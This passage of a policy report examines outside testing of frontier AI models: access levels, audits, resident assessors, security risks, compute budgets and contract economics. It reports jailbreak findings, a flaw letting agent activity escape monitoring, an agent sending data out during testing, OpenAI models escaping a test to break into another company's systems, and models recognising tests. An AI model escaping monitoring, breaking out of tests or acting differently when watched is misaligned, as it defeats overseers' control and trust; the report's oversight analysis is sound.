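Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the European code, and AL2 as the state of the art that leading developers could already provide. The code asks only for "appropriate" access, so this is their interpretation, based on public information about current practice. Few arrangements match a single level in every respect. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers AL2-level detail about their safeguards, but UK AISI had much less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than AL1 calls for.

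The levels are also defined inconsistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but places the model's raw reasoning and standing instructions in AL2, whereas the original places both in AL1. Two parties could therefore sign an agreement for "AL1 access" and expect different things. A contract would do better to list the items of access, perhaps using the levels as a starting point for negotiation.

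### What deep access has found

The best-documented results come from OpenAI's work with CAISI and UK AISI in 2025, which the company described in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and computer systems on a person's behalf. This access helped them understand how the product worked, and they later tested the released version.

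CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's agent. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The repair was very quick, but the product was already public when CAISI found the flaws. The case is good evidence that government testers can find serious problems a developer has missed, but weaker evidence for testing before release, since early access served mainly as preparation.

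UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the separate AI models that OpenAI uses to detect dangerous requests.

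UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The news site VentureBeat reported that red teams, or testers acting as attackers, exposed seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI responded by changing its software, its policy enforcement and how it trained its filters. It gives no overall repair time for these flaws, and the one-day figure applies only to the two flaws CAISI found. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and the institute retested after each round of changes. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker.

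Anthropic reported similar benefits from giving both institutes several versions of the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks, and the scores they produced. It redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left related weaknesses open. The UK AI Security Institute says its biosecurity work with the two companies has found dozens of vulnerabilities.

Most of these details come from the developers, who chose what to disclose and had reason to present the work as a success. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the rest. Nobody has published a comparison in which a second team tested the same system with ordinary access, so it is hard to say how many of the flaws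 required in-depth access to find. OpenAI acknowledges that some would have been much harder to find without it. Such flaws are also harder for criminals to find, which makes them less urgent on the day of release, but attackers can keep looking for longer than a testing period lasts.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Model testing shows what a model can do, while an audit checks whether the company does what it says. For example, if a developer states that it monitors everything its AI agents do on its internal network, a tester can't verify this by questioning the underlying model. Verifying it requires audit access, meaning access to the company's records, staff and internal controls.

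In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that risk comes from a company's computer systems, hardware and management together, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They want auditors to check a developer's claims and to assess its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI developers, so they stand to gain from demand for such work, but they also know the obstacles to it well.

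They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
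- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered.

These measure something different from the access levels in the table above. A tester with AL3 access could study every weight in a model and still have no proof that the company serves the same model to its customers. Somebody would have to inspect the company's systems to establish that. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

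### Assessors inside the company

The September paper by Charnock and colleagues goes further and proposes placing independent assessors inside the developer. They would usually work in its offices, with access comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks. They could test internal systems directly, interview staff, attend meetings and read incident reports. The developer would grant further requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give.

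In an early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that allowed agent activity to escape monitoring. METR judged that this flaw would be very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a strong argument for letting outside testers work inside the company.

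In the other trial, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to investigate how its agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six because they needed to clarify the data and request more complete records. Even on site, they could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had far too much material to read, including 1.2 million message-board entries, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

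Charnock and colleagues think that short visits leave too many gaps and recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The assessors would say if a removal affected their conclusions. Other industries already have resident inspectors, such as the two or more that the US nuclear regulator stations at each power plant.

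Assessors stationed permanently at a company may become reluctant to criticise engineers they have worked beside for years. Rotating the assessors would help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified. Where continuous work is not yet possible, the proposal favours regular visits of flexible length, with extra ones after serious incidents. Unannounced visits would show daily practice more accurately, but companies would probably be less willing to accept them, partly because they need time to arrange security.

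The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators, who would not be government officials. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised a team of them continuing access, desks and company laptops. Under the proposal, a government body would hear of a serious problem only if the company's management and board had failed to deal with it. A government that wanted to see the evidence itself would have to negotiate that right separately.

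### Secrets, leaks and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit these kinds of access. Even log-probabilities can allow an expert to work out parts of a model's size and design. Deeper access can reveal more, and in the worst case it could help someone recover the weights. People who assess several companies may also unintentionally carry useful knowledge from one to another.

Access given to outsiders has leaked before. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Neither case involved a government tester, but a password stolen from one would also let an outsider in.

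Government testing also carries such risks. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute detected data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had given the AI agent open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the agent's full capabilities. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

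Hurel and her co-authors wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They match seven types of access with seven security risks, such as theft of the model, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. They rate each combination that poses a risk as low, medium or high. Permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous type overall. Simple questioning is among the least dangerous, but a thief could still use the answers to train an imitation.

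For each risk, the framework proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls. For example, passwords should expire automatically, and an evaluator's contract should set a deadline, in hours, for telling the developer about a dangerous capability. Developers would handle the technical controls, and developers and evaluators would share most of the rest. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts and call their ratings indicative. The project, which Google supported, covers only private evaluators. A later RUSI analysis, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, treats government access as a separate category, in which the state claims a right to see a model before anyone else. Most of the technical controls would still suit a government laboratory.

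Developers also worry about what an assessor might find. A report on a failed safeguard could damage a company's reputation, and a court might order its disclosure, as when a US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Redaction and confidentiality agreements reduce this risk but cannot remove it. Charnock and colleagues say developers will largely have to accept it, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems.

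Access also requires staff time, which can be considerable. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with government testers during critical phases, and OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save some of this work, but the engineers who understand the safeguards would still have to answer questions, often in the weeks before a launch when they are busiest.

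Testing on the developer's premises addresses several of the security concerns. The model's weights stay on site, the company can supply and monitor the laptops, and testers can read sensitive documents in a locked room. This arrangement is less suitable if the government's test questions are secret, because the developer might see them and train its next model on them, even by accident.

Secure enclaves are meant to protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing the data. CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined is about methods of this kind, and OpenMined's software for them is called PySyft.

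OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot in which OpenMined worked with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic to run a small biology test inside an enclave, using an openly available model in place of Anthropic's own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an auditing research group, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

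This is real progress on a problem that has held testing back, but Flash-Lite is a lightweight model and was well behind the frontier by the time of the announcement. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools will probably have to become more efficient and take less work to operate before developers can rely on them for large evaluations. The Singapore test also ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust the enclave to keep Google out.

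## Who supplies and pays for the compute

Frontier models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, use software tools and check their own results. Testers must limit how much computation, or compute, an agent may use before an attempt counts as a failure. They usually measure this in tokens, the short units of text a model processes. If the limit is too low, a capable agent may fail only because it ran out of tokens. An agreement that promises access without specifying an amount of compute therefore lets the developer influence how dangerous its model appears, perhaps without intending to.

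### How the token budget changes the result

UK AISI has studied this effect mainly with simulated cyberattacks. In one test, "The Last Ones", a model attempts a 32-step attack on an imitation company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who capped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have wrongly concluded that no model could complete the attack.

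Shorter tasks follow the same pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with the security company Irregular in which models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so going from 25 million tokens to 50 million gains roughly as much as going from one million to two, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens.

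The token budget also affects forecasts. UK AISI measures cyber tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Officials who saw only the low-budget results would underestimate both what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

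Extra compute raises scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared results at the compute budgets testers usually publish with results at much larger ones. With the larger budgets, scores on a set of very hard mathematics problems rose by about 12 percentage points on average, although the gain varied a great deal between models, while scores on a software engineering test and a medical test rose by less than half a point. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. None of the seven tests measured a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, so it is unclear how much compute an agreement should provide for testing that.

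A fixed token limit in a contract would soon be out of date. On the short cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even those scores understate what the models can do. UK AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. An agreement could likewise let testers continue until the results level off, up to a maximum that protects the developer.

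Testers also need to repeat each test. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts (CAISI, 2026). A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 73% chance of failing three times in a row, so a tester who had only enough compute for three attempts would probably have missed this ability.

The speed of access matters as well as the total amount of compute. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits, which cap how fast a customer can use a model, may prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. Ten attempts at The Last Ones can use a billion tokens. At a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, those attempts would take almost seven days, longer than UK AISI had for all its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

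### Three ways to host a test

The public documents on testing agreements don't make clear who pays for the compute when UK AISI or CAISI tests a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). There are three basic possibilities.

| Arrangement | Who can see the test questions | Who can slow or stop the test | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model and gives free credits | The developer, unless technical protections prevent it | The developer | The developer |
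| The developer hosts the model and the state pays for use | The developer, unless technical protections prevent it | The developer, although a paid contract can guarantee a speed | The state |
| The state runs the model on its own secure machines | Only the state | The state, once it has the weights | The state pays for machines, power and staff; the developer has to help with the transfer |

Free credits are the simplest to arrange because the developer already has the model running and its engineers can fix problems as they arise. But the developer's computers process every question testers send, so the company could record those questions. It can promise not to, but testers would find this hard to verify without something like the secure enclaves described above.

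Paying for the compute gives the government a customer's rights, such as a refund if the service is slower than promised, but it does not make the test questions any more private. Once a model is on sale, testers could hide their identity from the developer by opening an ordinary account, perhaps through a cloud company. They cannot do this before release, because the developer is then the only supplier and knows every user.

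Running the model on government machines gives testers the most control. This is straightforward with open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can host them privately without any data returning to the developer. Running a closed model this way is much harder, because the developer would have to send the weights to a government computer and trust the government to keep them safe. CAISI can test in classified environments, but NIST's announcement does not state whether developers send weights there.

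How a model is hosted can limit testing even when nobody intends it to. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of what CAISI called the specifics of the model's hosting setup. As a result, their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came from one benchmark of 41 tasks and was less certain than their estimates for other models. CAISI did not explain the problem, so the case is not evidence that anyone throttled the test.

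### What the institutes have to spend

News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts UK AISI's government backing at £360 million. This is probably a total for several years, since its annual funding is £66 million. In October the government announced an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

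DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees UK AISI a dedicated share of the country's public AI supercomputers, partly so that the institute can operate independently. The institute decides how to use this share. The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had about 5,448 NVIDIA AI chips in July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. DSIT plans to expand the whole network from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030 (an exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations per second).

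The institute can use these machines for open models, simulated networks and its own research, but it can run a closed model on them only if the developer provides the weights. UK AISI could therefore have more chips than it needs and still depend on OpenAI's or Anthropic's computers to test those companies' newest models.

CAISI's funding has been $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need.

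### Free credits and independence

The main objection to free credits is that they make a tester depend on the company it is testing. A developer that disliked a report could offer fewer credits for the next model without having to give a reason. Testers who expected this might soften their conclusions or avoid expensive tests that were likely to produce bad news. Even if they did neither, outsiders would have reason to wonder whether they had.

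The British government already accepts help from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to support a new AI Biosecurity Lab. These contributions support research rather than tests of the donors' models, and there is no public evidence that they have influenced a test. But accepting them makes it harder for the government to object on principle to free credits for testing.

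Defenders of free credits reply that a small institute would exhaust its budget if it paid list prices. Published prices allow a rough check. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that one attempt at The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, has a list price five times as high. The same attempt with Mythos Preview would cost about $425, assuming a similar mix of input and output tokens.

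| Part of the test | Size | Cost at Opus prices | Cost at Mythos Preview prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 10 attempts, 100 million tokens each | $850 | $4,250 |
| Short cyber tasks | 96 tasks, 5 attempts each, up to 50 million tokens per attempt | $4,800 | $24,000 |
| Week-long tasks (hypothetical) | 20 tasks, 5 attempts each, 1 billion tokens per attempt | $85,000 | $425,000 |

The figures for short tasks are based on $10 per attempt at Opus prices, the average across several models in the experiment with Irregular. The figures for week-long tasks use the same price per token as The Last Ones. They are based on one billion tokens, a cautious assumption because UK AISI expects week-long work to need billions.

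At Mythos Preview prices, the first two parts cost about $28,000 per model. CAISI could test twelve models a year for about $340,000, or 3.4% of its budget, so the reply is wrong about cyber tests of the present size. Adding the week-long tasks would raise the annual bill to about $5.4 million, more than half of CAISI's budget, without covering biological and chemical risks or repeat tests after a developer changes its safeguards. The same bill would be less than a tenth of UK AISI's annual funding.

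The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, depending on how the testers set up the agent. Testers can save money by stopping once a result is precise enough and using the remaining tokens on uncertain cases, as the UK AI Security Institute has proposed. This works best if the agreement gives testers one pool of tokens instead of a fixed amount for each task.

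As a sensible compromise, the government could pay for its standard tests and accept free credits only for the longest ones. The developer would commit to a fixed amount of credits before testing began, regardless of the findings. CAISI might need a separate purchase contract for the compute it pays for, since NIST's research agreements do not let it pay partners.

### Land, power and supercomputers as something to offer

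Governments could also ask for testing access in return for helping developers build data centres. A large data centre needs a site, planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid, all of which the state controls or influences. The US government, for example, could offer federal land.

Britain's main offer is its AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps companies obtain land and power for data centres. The government wants each core site to be able to supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and at least one to exceed a gigawatt. DSIT's roadmap lists three actions on these zones, covering energy, jobs and local employers' use of AI. None includes a request for access to companies' models.

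Time on public supercomputers is a weaker offer. British start-ups can receive up to one million hours of chip time on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. This is valuable to a small company, but frontier developers have access to far more. DSIT set aside up to £2 billion for public computing until 2030, while the largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025.

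FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that industry partners have pledged a combined $2.5 billion, including compute, model access and tokens, to the Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up science. A government that relies on companies for such help is in a weaker position to make demands of them. But the $5.4 million testing bill above is only about 0.2% of the amount pledged, so the cost of tokens alone is a poor reason for refusing to support testing.

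There is no clear public example of a government trading land, power or compute for testing access. The British memoranda come closest because they cover both infrastructure and work with UK AISI, but they don't make either an enforceable condition of the other. CAISI's unpublished agreements could contain such a trade.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests such an exchange for models that a developer uses internally and may never release. It recommends that developers tell selected government agencies what these models can do, how the company has tested them and which safety measures are in place. In return, the government could offer access to energy and help with security. The paper mentions this only briefly, as one possible partnership, and does not work out the terms.

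The idea is promising because it gives a developer a commercial reason to accept oversight before anyone knows what the tests will find. It would also partly make up for the government having no fee to withhold. But once a data centre has its grid connection, the developer has received most of the benefit, while the government may still be waiting for access to models that do not yet exist. Granting power in stages would help, and so would a right to withdraw public support, if the government were prepared to use it.

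A developer could also take its data centre to a country that set no testing conditions, or rent capacity from a cloud company that had made no commitment on testing. The government would need to bind both the developer that trains the model and the company that owns the data centre. The government would also gain an interest in the project's success. A minister who had promised a region thousands of jobs from a data centre might be reluctant to publish a test result that threatened those jobs, so the testers should not report to the officials who negotiate the site.

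## Why a testing agreement cannot specify everything

Better drafting could have filled some of the gaps in existing testing agreements, such as the meaning of "priority technical access". Other gaps would probably remain however carefully the parties wrote, for reasons economists have studied since the 1980s in the theory of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, so the more useful questions are who benefits from the gaps and which ones are worth filling.

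### Who decides when the contract is silent

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) distinguishes specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights of control, which cover everything the contract leaves out. The owner of an asset holds the residual rights over it. For example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then wants a second print run that the contract does not mention. Because the printer owns the press, it decides whether to print more and can charge for agreeing.

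*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), develops another example from the 1986 paper. A power station next to a coal mine needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and nobody knows in advance which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. The contract may allow the mine to deliver high-ash coal, and the mine can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal because the station has no other supplier nearby. Economists call this hold-up. A company that expects hold-up may build its power station somewhere less convenient to avoid depending on one mine.

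In the formal model, two managers sign a contract and each then makes an investment that the contract cannot specify. Later they face a decision that the contract could not specify either. By then they both understand the decision, so they bargain over it, reach the efficient result and split the gain equally. But the investments they made earlier are usually inefficient. Each manager chooses an investment *a* so that

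½ B′(*a*, no deal) + ½ B′(*a*, deal) = 0,

where B′ is the extra benefit, net of cost, from investing slightly more. The efficient choice would put all the weight on the "deal" term. The managers always reach a deal, but the threat of having none still distorts what they invest. Ownership matters because it determines what each of them could do without a deal.

A government makes similar investments when it builds tests for one developer's models. If officials expect the developer to restrict deep access later, they may build only tests that work through a model's ordinary interface, which are less useful but a safer investment.

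When a testing agreement doesn't cover a question about the model, the developer decides it, because the developer owns the weights and usually the computers. For example, if the agreement doesn't mention checkpoints, testers get them only if the developer is willing. The government likewise controls its own assets, so a developer cannot insist on seeing secret test questions unless the government has agreed to show them.

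The power station could solve its problem by buying the mine, but a government can't easily do the equivalent. Hart and the economist John Moore later found that assets which depend on each other should have one owner, and that indispensable people should own the assets they work with. Both findings support leaving a model with its developer. Hart also notes that buying the mine would achieve little if nobody could replace its manager. Similarly, a government that obtained a copy of the weights would still need the engineers who understand the model and its safeguards.

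### Why the gaps arise

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) lists the three reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts: events are hard to foresee, terms covering them are costly to write, and those terms are costly to enforce in court.

Drafters cannot foresee every event. The American agreements of 2024 probably contain no clause on models that escape an internal test and break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

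Other situations are easy to imagine but too numerous to write down. If access could vary by four versions of a model, three safeguard settings, five kinds of interface and four compute budgets, there would be 240 combinations, before accounting for what the testers are looking for. Most would never matter, and once a particular model exists, the two sides may need to discuss only two or three.

Third, some facts are observable but not verifiable, meaning that both parties know them but neither can prove them to a court or arbitrator at a reasonable cost. For example, a developer's engineers might answer testers' questions slowly and unhelpfully. The testers would notice, but a judge would see only polite emails. Proof is even harder when CAISI tests in a classified setting, because the evidence of poor access may itself be classified.

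The gaps in a testing agreement have different causes, which call for different remedies. It is easier to write terms for an unforeseen event, or for a combination of events that nobody listed, after it has happened, but waiting does not help a government prove that an engineer was unhelpful.

Gaps can also be deliberate. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with the goals that designers set for AI systems, and lists strategic silence as one reason for gaps. A party may avoid a subject because raising it would reveal something. For instance, a developer that plans to keep its strongest model for internal use has little reason to propose a clause on internal models.

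Grossman and Hart's theory may even be too optimistic about testing agreements, because it assumes that both parties can see everything the contract leaves out. A government may not know that a model exists, let alone how much the developer has withheld.

### How a contractor can cut quality without breaking the contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. In the paper's model, a contractor can cut costs, but doing so lowers quality. The contract is too vague to forbid this, and the government can see the decline but cannot prove it in court.

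Society does best if the contractor stops cutting costs when *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*, where one more unit of effort saves exactly one unit after subtracting the harm to quality. But the contractor keeps the savings without bearing the harm, so it continues until *c′(e) = 1* and cuts too much. It also makes too few improvements, because it has to negotiate a higher price with the government to earn anything from a better service, and in the model it gets only half the gain.

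The paper applies this to private prisons. One Tennessee contract from 1990 required that a quarter of security staff have at least a year's experience during the first year, but it included little else about staff quality. The industry's 463 standards for adult prisons mostly require written policies without specifying their contents. A testing agreement that required a developer to have "an access policy" would have the same weakness.

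The contract for a detention centre in New Jersey specified the types of workers the operator, ESMOR, should employ, but ESMOR was still able to hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Incomplete terms were only part of the problem, because ESMOR had also broken explicit terms on training, and the immigration service had done too little to enforce them. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic evidence on the quality of private prisons.

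In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) used defence contracts to study a US rule that makes agencies publicise certain contract opportunities. Attracting more bidders lowered prices but led to more delays and cost overruns. This is consistent with the idea that price pressure can damage parts of the work that the contract protects poorly.

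A developer that gives a government testing access has the same reason to save money as a prison operator, but less reason to do the job well. It usually receives no fee, so it cannot ask for a higher fee if it builds a better interface for testers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can give a government deep or shallow access to a model. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars.

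| Access | Cost to the developer | Value to the state | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Shallow | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The state and the developer can both tell deep access from shallow, but a court can verify only that access was given. Suppose they expect deep access and agree on a price of 12, which would leave each with a gain of 8. If the developer gives shallow access instead, it still receives the 12, and its gain rises to 11. The state has paid 12 for something worth 5, so it loses 7. The joint surplus falls from 16 to 4.

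A higher price wouldn't help, because the developer would be paid the same whichever level of access it gave and would still save 3 by giving shallow access. A government that understood this would offer at most 5, and the two sides would settle for shallow access even though both could have done much better.

Here the developer saves 3 and destroys 15 in value, which is worse than the cases Hart and colleagues mainly analyse. Their model assumes that cutting quality saves at least as much as it destroys, although they recognise that it can destroy more, for instance when a contractor fails to train prison guards.

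The example leaves out the benefit developers get from learning what the tests find. Suppose there is no fee, and shallow testing costs the developer 1 but finds problems that would have cost it 2, for a net gain of 1. The developer would choose deep testing only if the findings were worth more than 5 to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes given government testers more than the minimum, which suggests that the benefits to a developer can be large enough. They are likely to be largest for flaws that embarrass the company or harm its customers, and smaller for risks that fall mostly on everyone else.

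### Hard cases

An agreement to test new models may not settle whether an updated model counts as new. The American agreements of 2024 covered major new models, but developers choose their models' names and version numbers, so they can present a large change as a small one. Anthropic broke no public agreement when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testing before release. Even if a contract had covered "new" models only, Anthropic could have argued that 5.1 was just an update of Mythos 5.

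An agreement could instead define a new model by the amount of extra training. This is easy to measure, but a developer could make a model more capable in practice without further training, since a larger token budget lets the best models complete much longer tasks. A threshold based on test scores would be closer to what officials care about, but the developer would normally run the test and learn the result first. The safest clause would require access if any one of several triggers occurred, such as extra training, a new tool or a higher score.

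**Is a model deployed if only the company uses it?** Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company could use such a model for months to write code and run experiments while maintaining that it had not deployed the model. The White House order would not help much, because its access period starts only if the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners.

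A contract could define deployment as the first use by anyone outside the team that trained the model, or as the point when a certain number of employees or AI agents have access. Either definition would be fairly clear, but the evidence that deployment had occurred would be in the developer's own logs, so the government would need audit access to them.

UK AISI could not be sure that the tested version of GPT-5.5 was the one released. The parties to an agreement could at least check whether the weights are identical by recording a hash of the tested weights and comparing it with the hash of the released ones. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if any part of the file changes.

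A hash of a model's weights can show that they changed, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a trivial error changes the hash, just as months of retraining would. It also misses changes to filters, tools and standing instructions, which can make a product safer or more dangerous. A better clause would require a record of every change after testing and let testers repeat their work after certain kinds of change. Somebody would still have to confirm that customers were using the recorded version.

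A contract that requires only a passing score doesn't address whether a good result should count if the model knows it is being tested. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request, but its written reasoning includes remarks that it is probably in a test. The developer has met the requirement, but officials may reasonably doubt that the model would behave the same way with a criminal.

The parties could agree that testers get extra days to build more realistic tests if the model mentions being tested in more than, say, 5% of its answers. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of such remarks would not show that it was unaware. This problem is more basic than proving something to a court, because neither the government nor the developer knows how the model would have behaved outside the test. A contract can at best determine which party the doubt disadvantages,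 for example by treating the result as inconclusive and delaying the release.

### Could the parties agree on values instead?

Maskin and Tirole accept that nobody can describe every future event, but they deny that this alone makes contracts inefficient. If the parties can forecast how much different outcomes will be worth to them, they can agree on those values now and add the physical details later. For example, a government could contract in 2026 for access worth 20 at a cost of 4, then specify what kind of access it wants in 2028, once the model exists.

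This works only if the parties report their costs and benefits honestly. Maskin and Tirole show how challenges and fines could make them do so. Suppose the developer claims that the access the government wants would cost it 15. If the government challenges this claim, the developer pays the government a fine of 20 and receives an offer of 10 to provide the access. If the true cost is 4, the developer gains 6 by accepting, which exposes its lie. If the true cost is 15, the developer refuses, and the government pays 40 to an outsider for making a false challenge. Neither side would want to lie or make a false challenge, so nobody would pay a fine.

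Renegotiation can ruin this arrangement. Suppose the developer has lied but refuses the offer of 10 anyway. The government now owes 40 to an outsider, and both parties would prefer to rewrite the contract and keep the money. If they split it equally, the developer receives 20. This is more than the 6 it would have gained by accepting, and it cancels out the fine, so the developer loses nothing by lying.

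Maskin and Tirole reply that a lottery can solve this problem if the parties are even slightly averse to risk. After a failed challenge, the challenger would pay the other party a random amount. With the right odds, the challenger would dread the payment while the recipient would expect no benefit. A public agency could hardly risk its budget on such a lottery, but Maskin and Tirole want to find out what fully rational parties could achieve and don't recommend these schemes for practical use.

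*Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) presents a model in which a detailed contract may be little better than none if the parties can't commit to not renegotiating it and might turn out to need any of a very large number of things.

Testing agreements seem closer to Hart and Moore's case. CAISI had already renegotiated its first agreements by May 2026 to match new policy, so developers have little reason to believe terms will stay fixed. The challenge procedure also requires the government to know the developer's true cost, because otherwise a challenge would risk a large fine. And it assumes that both sides agree on how likely each outcome is, which Maskin and Tirole admit is a strong assumption. A government and a developer may disagree greatly about the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, and therefore about the value of deep access.

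The dispute is mainly about how economists should explain incomplete contracts. Maskin and Tirole agree that the costs of foreseeing contingencies and writing terms matter in practice. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) calls the literature's conclusions about ownership valuable.

### When a looser contract is better

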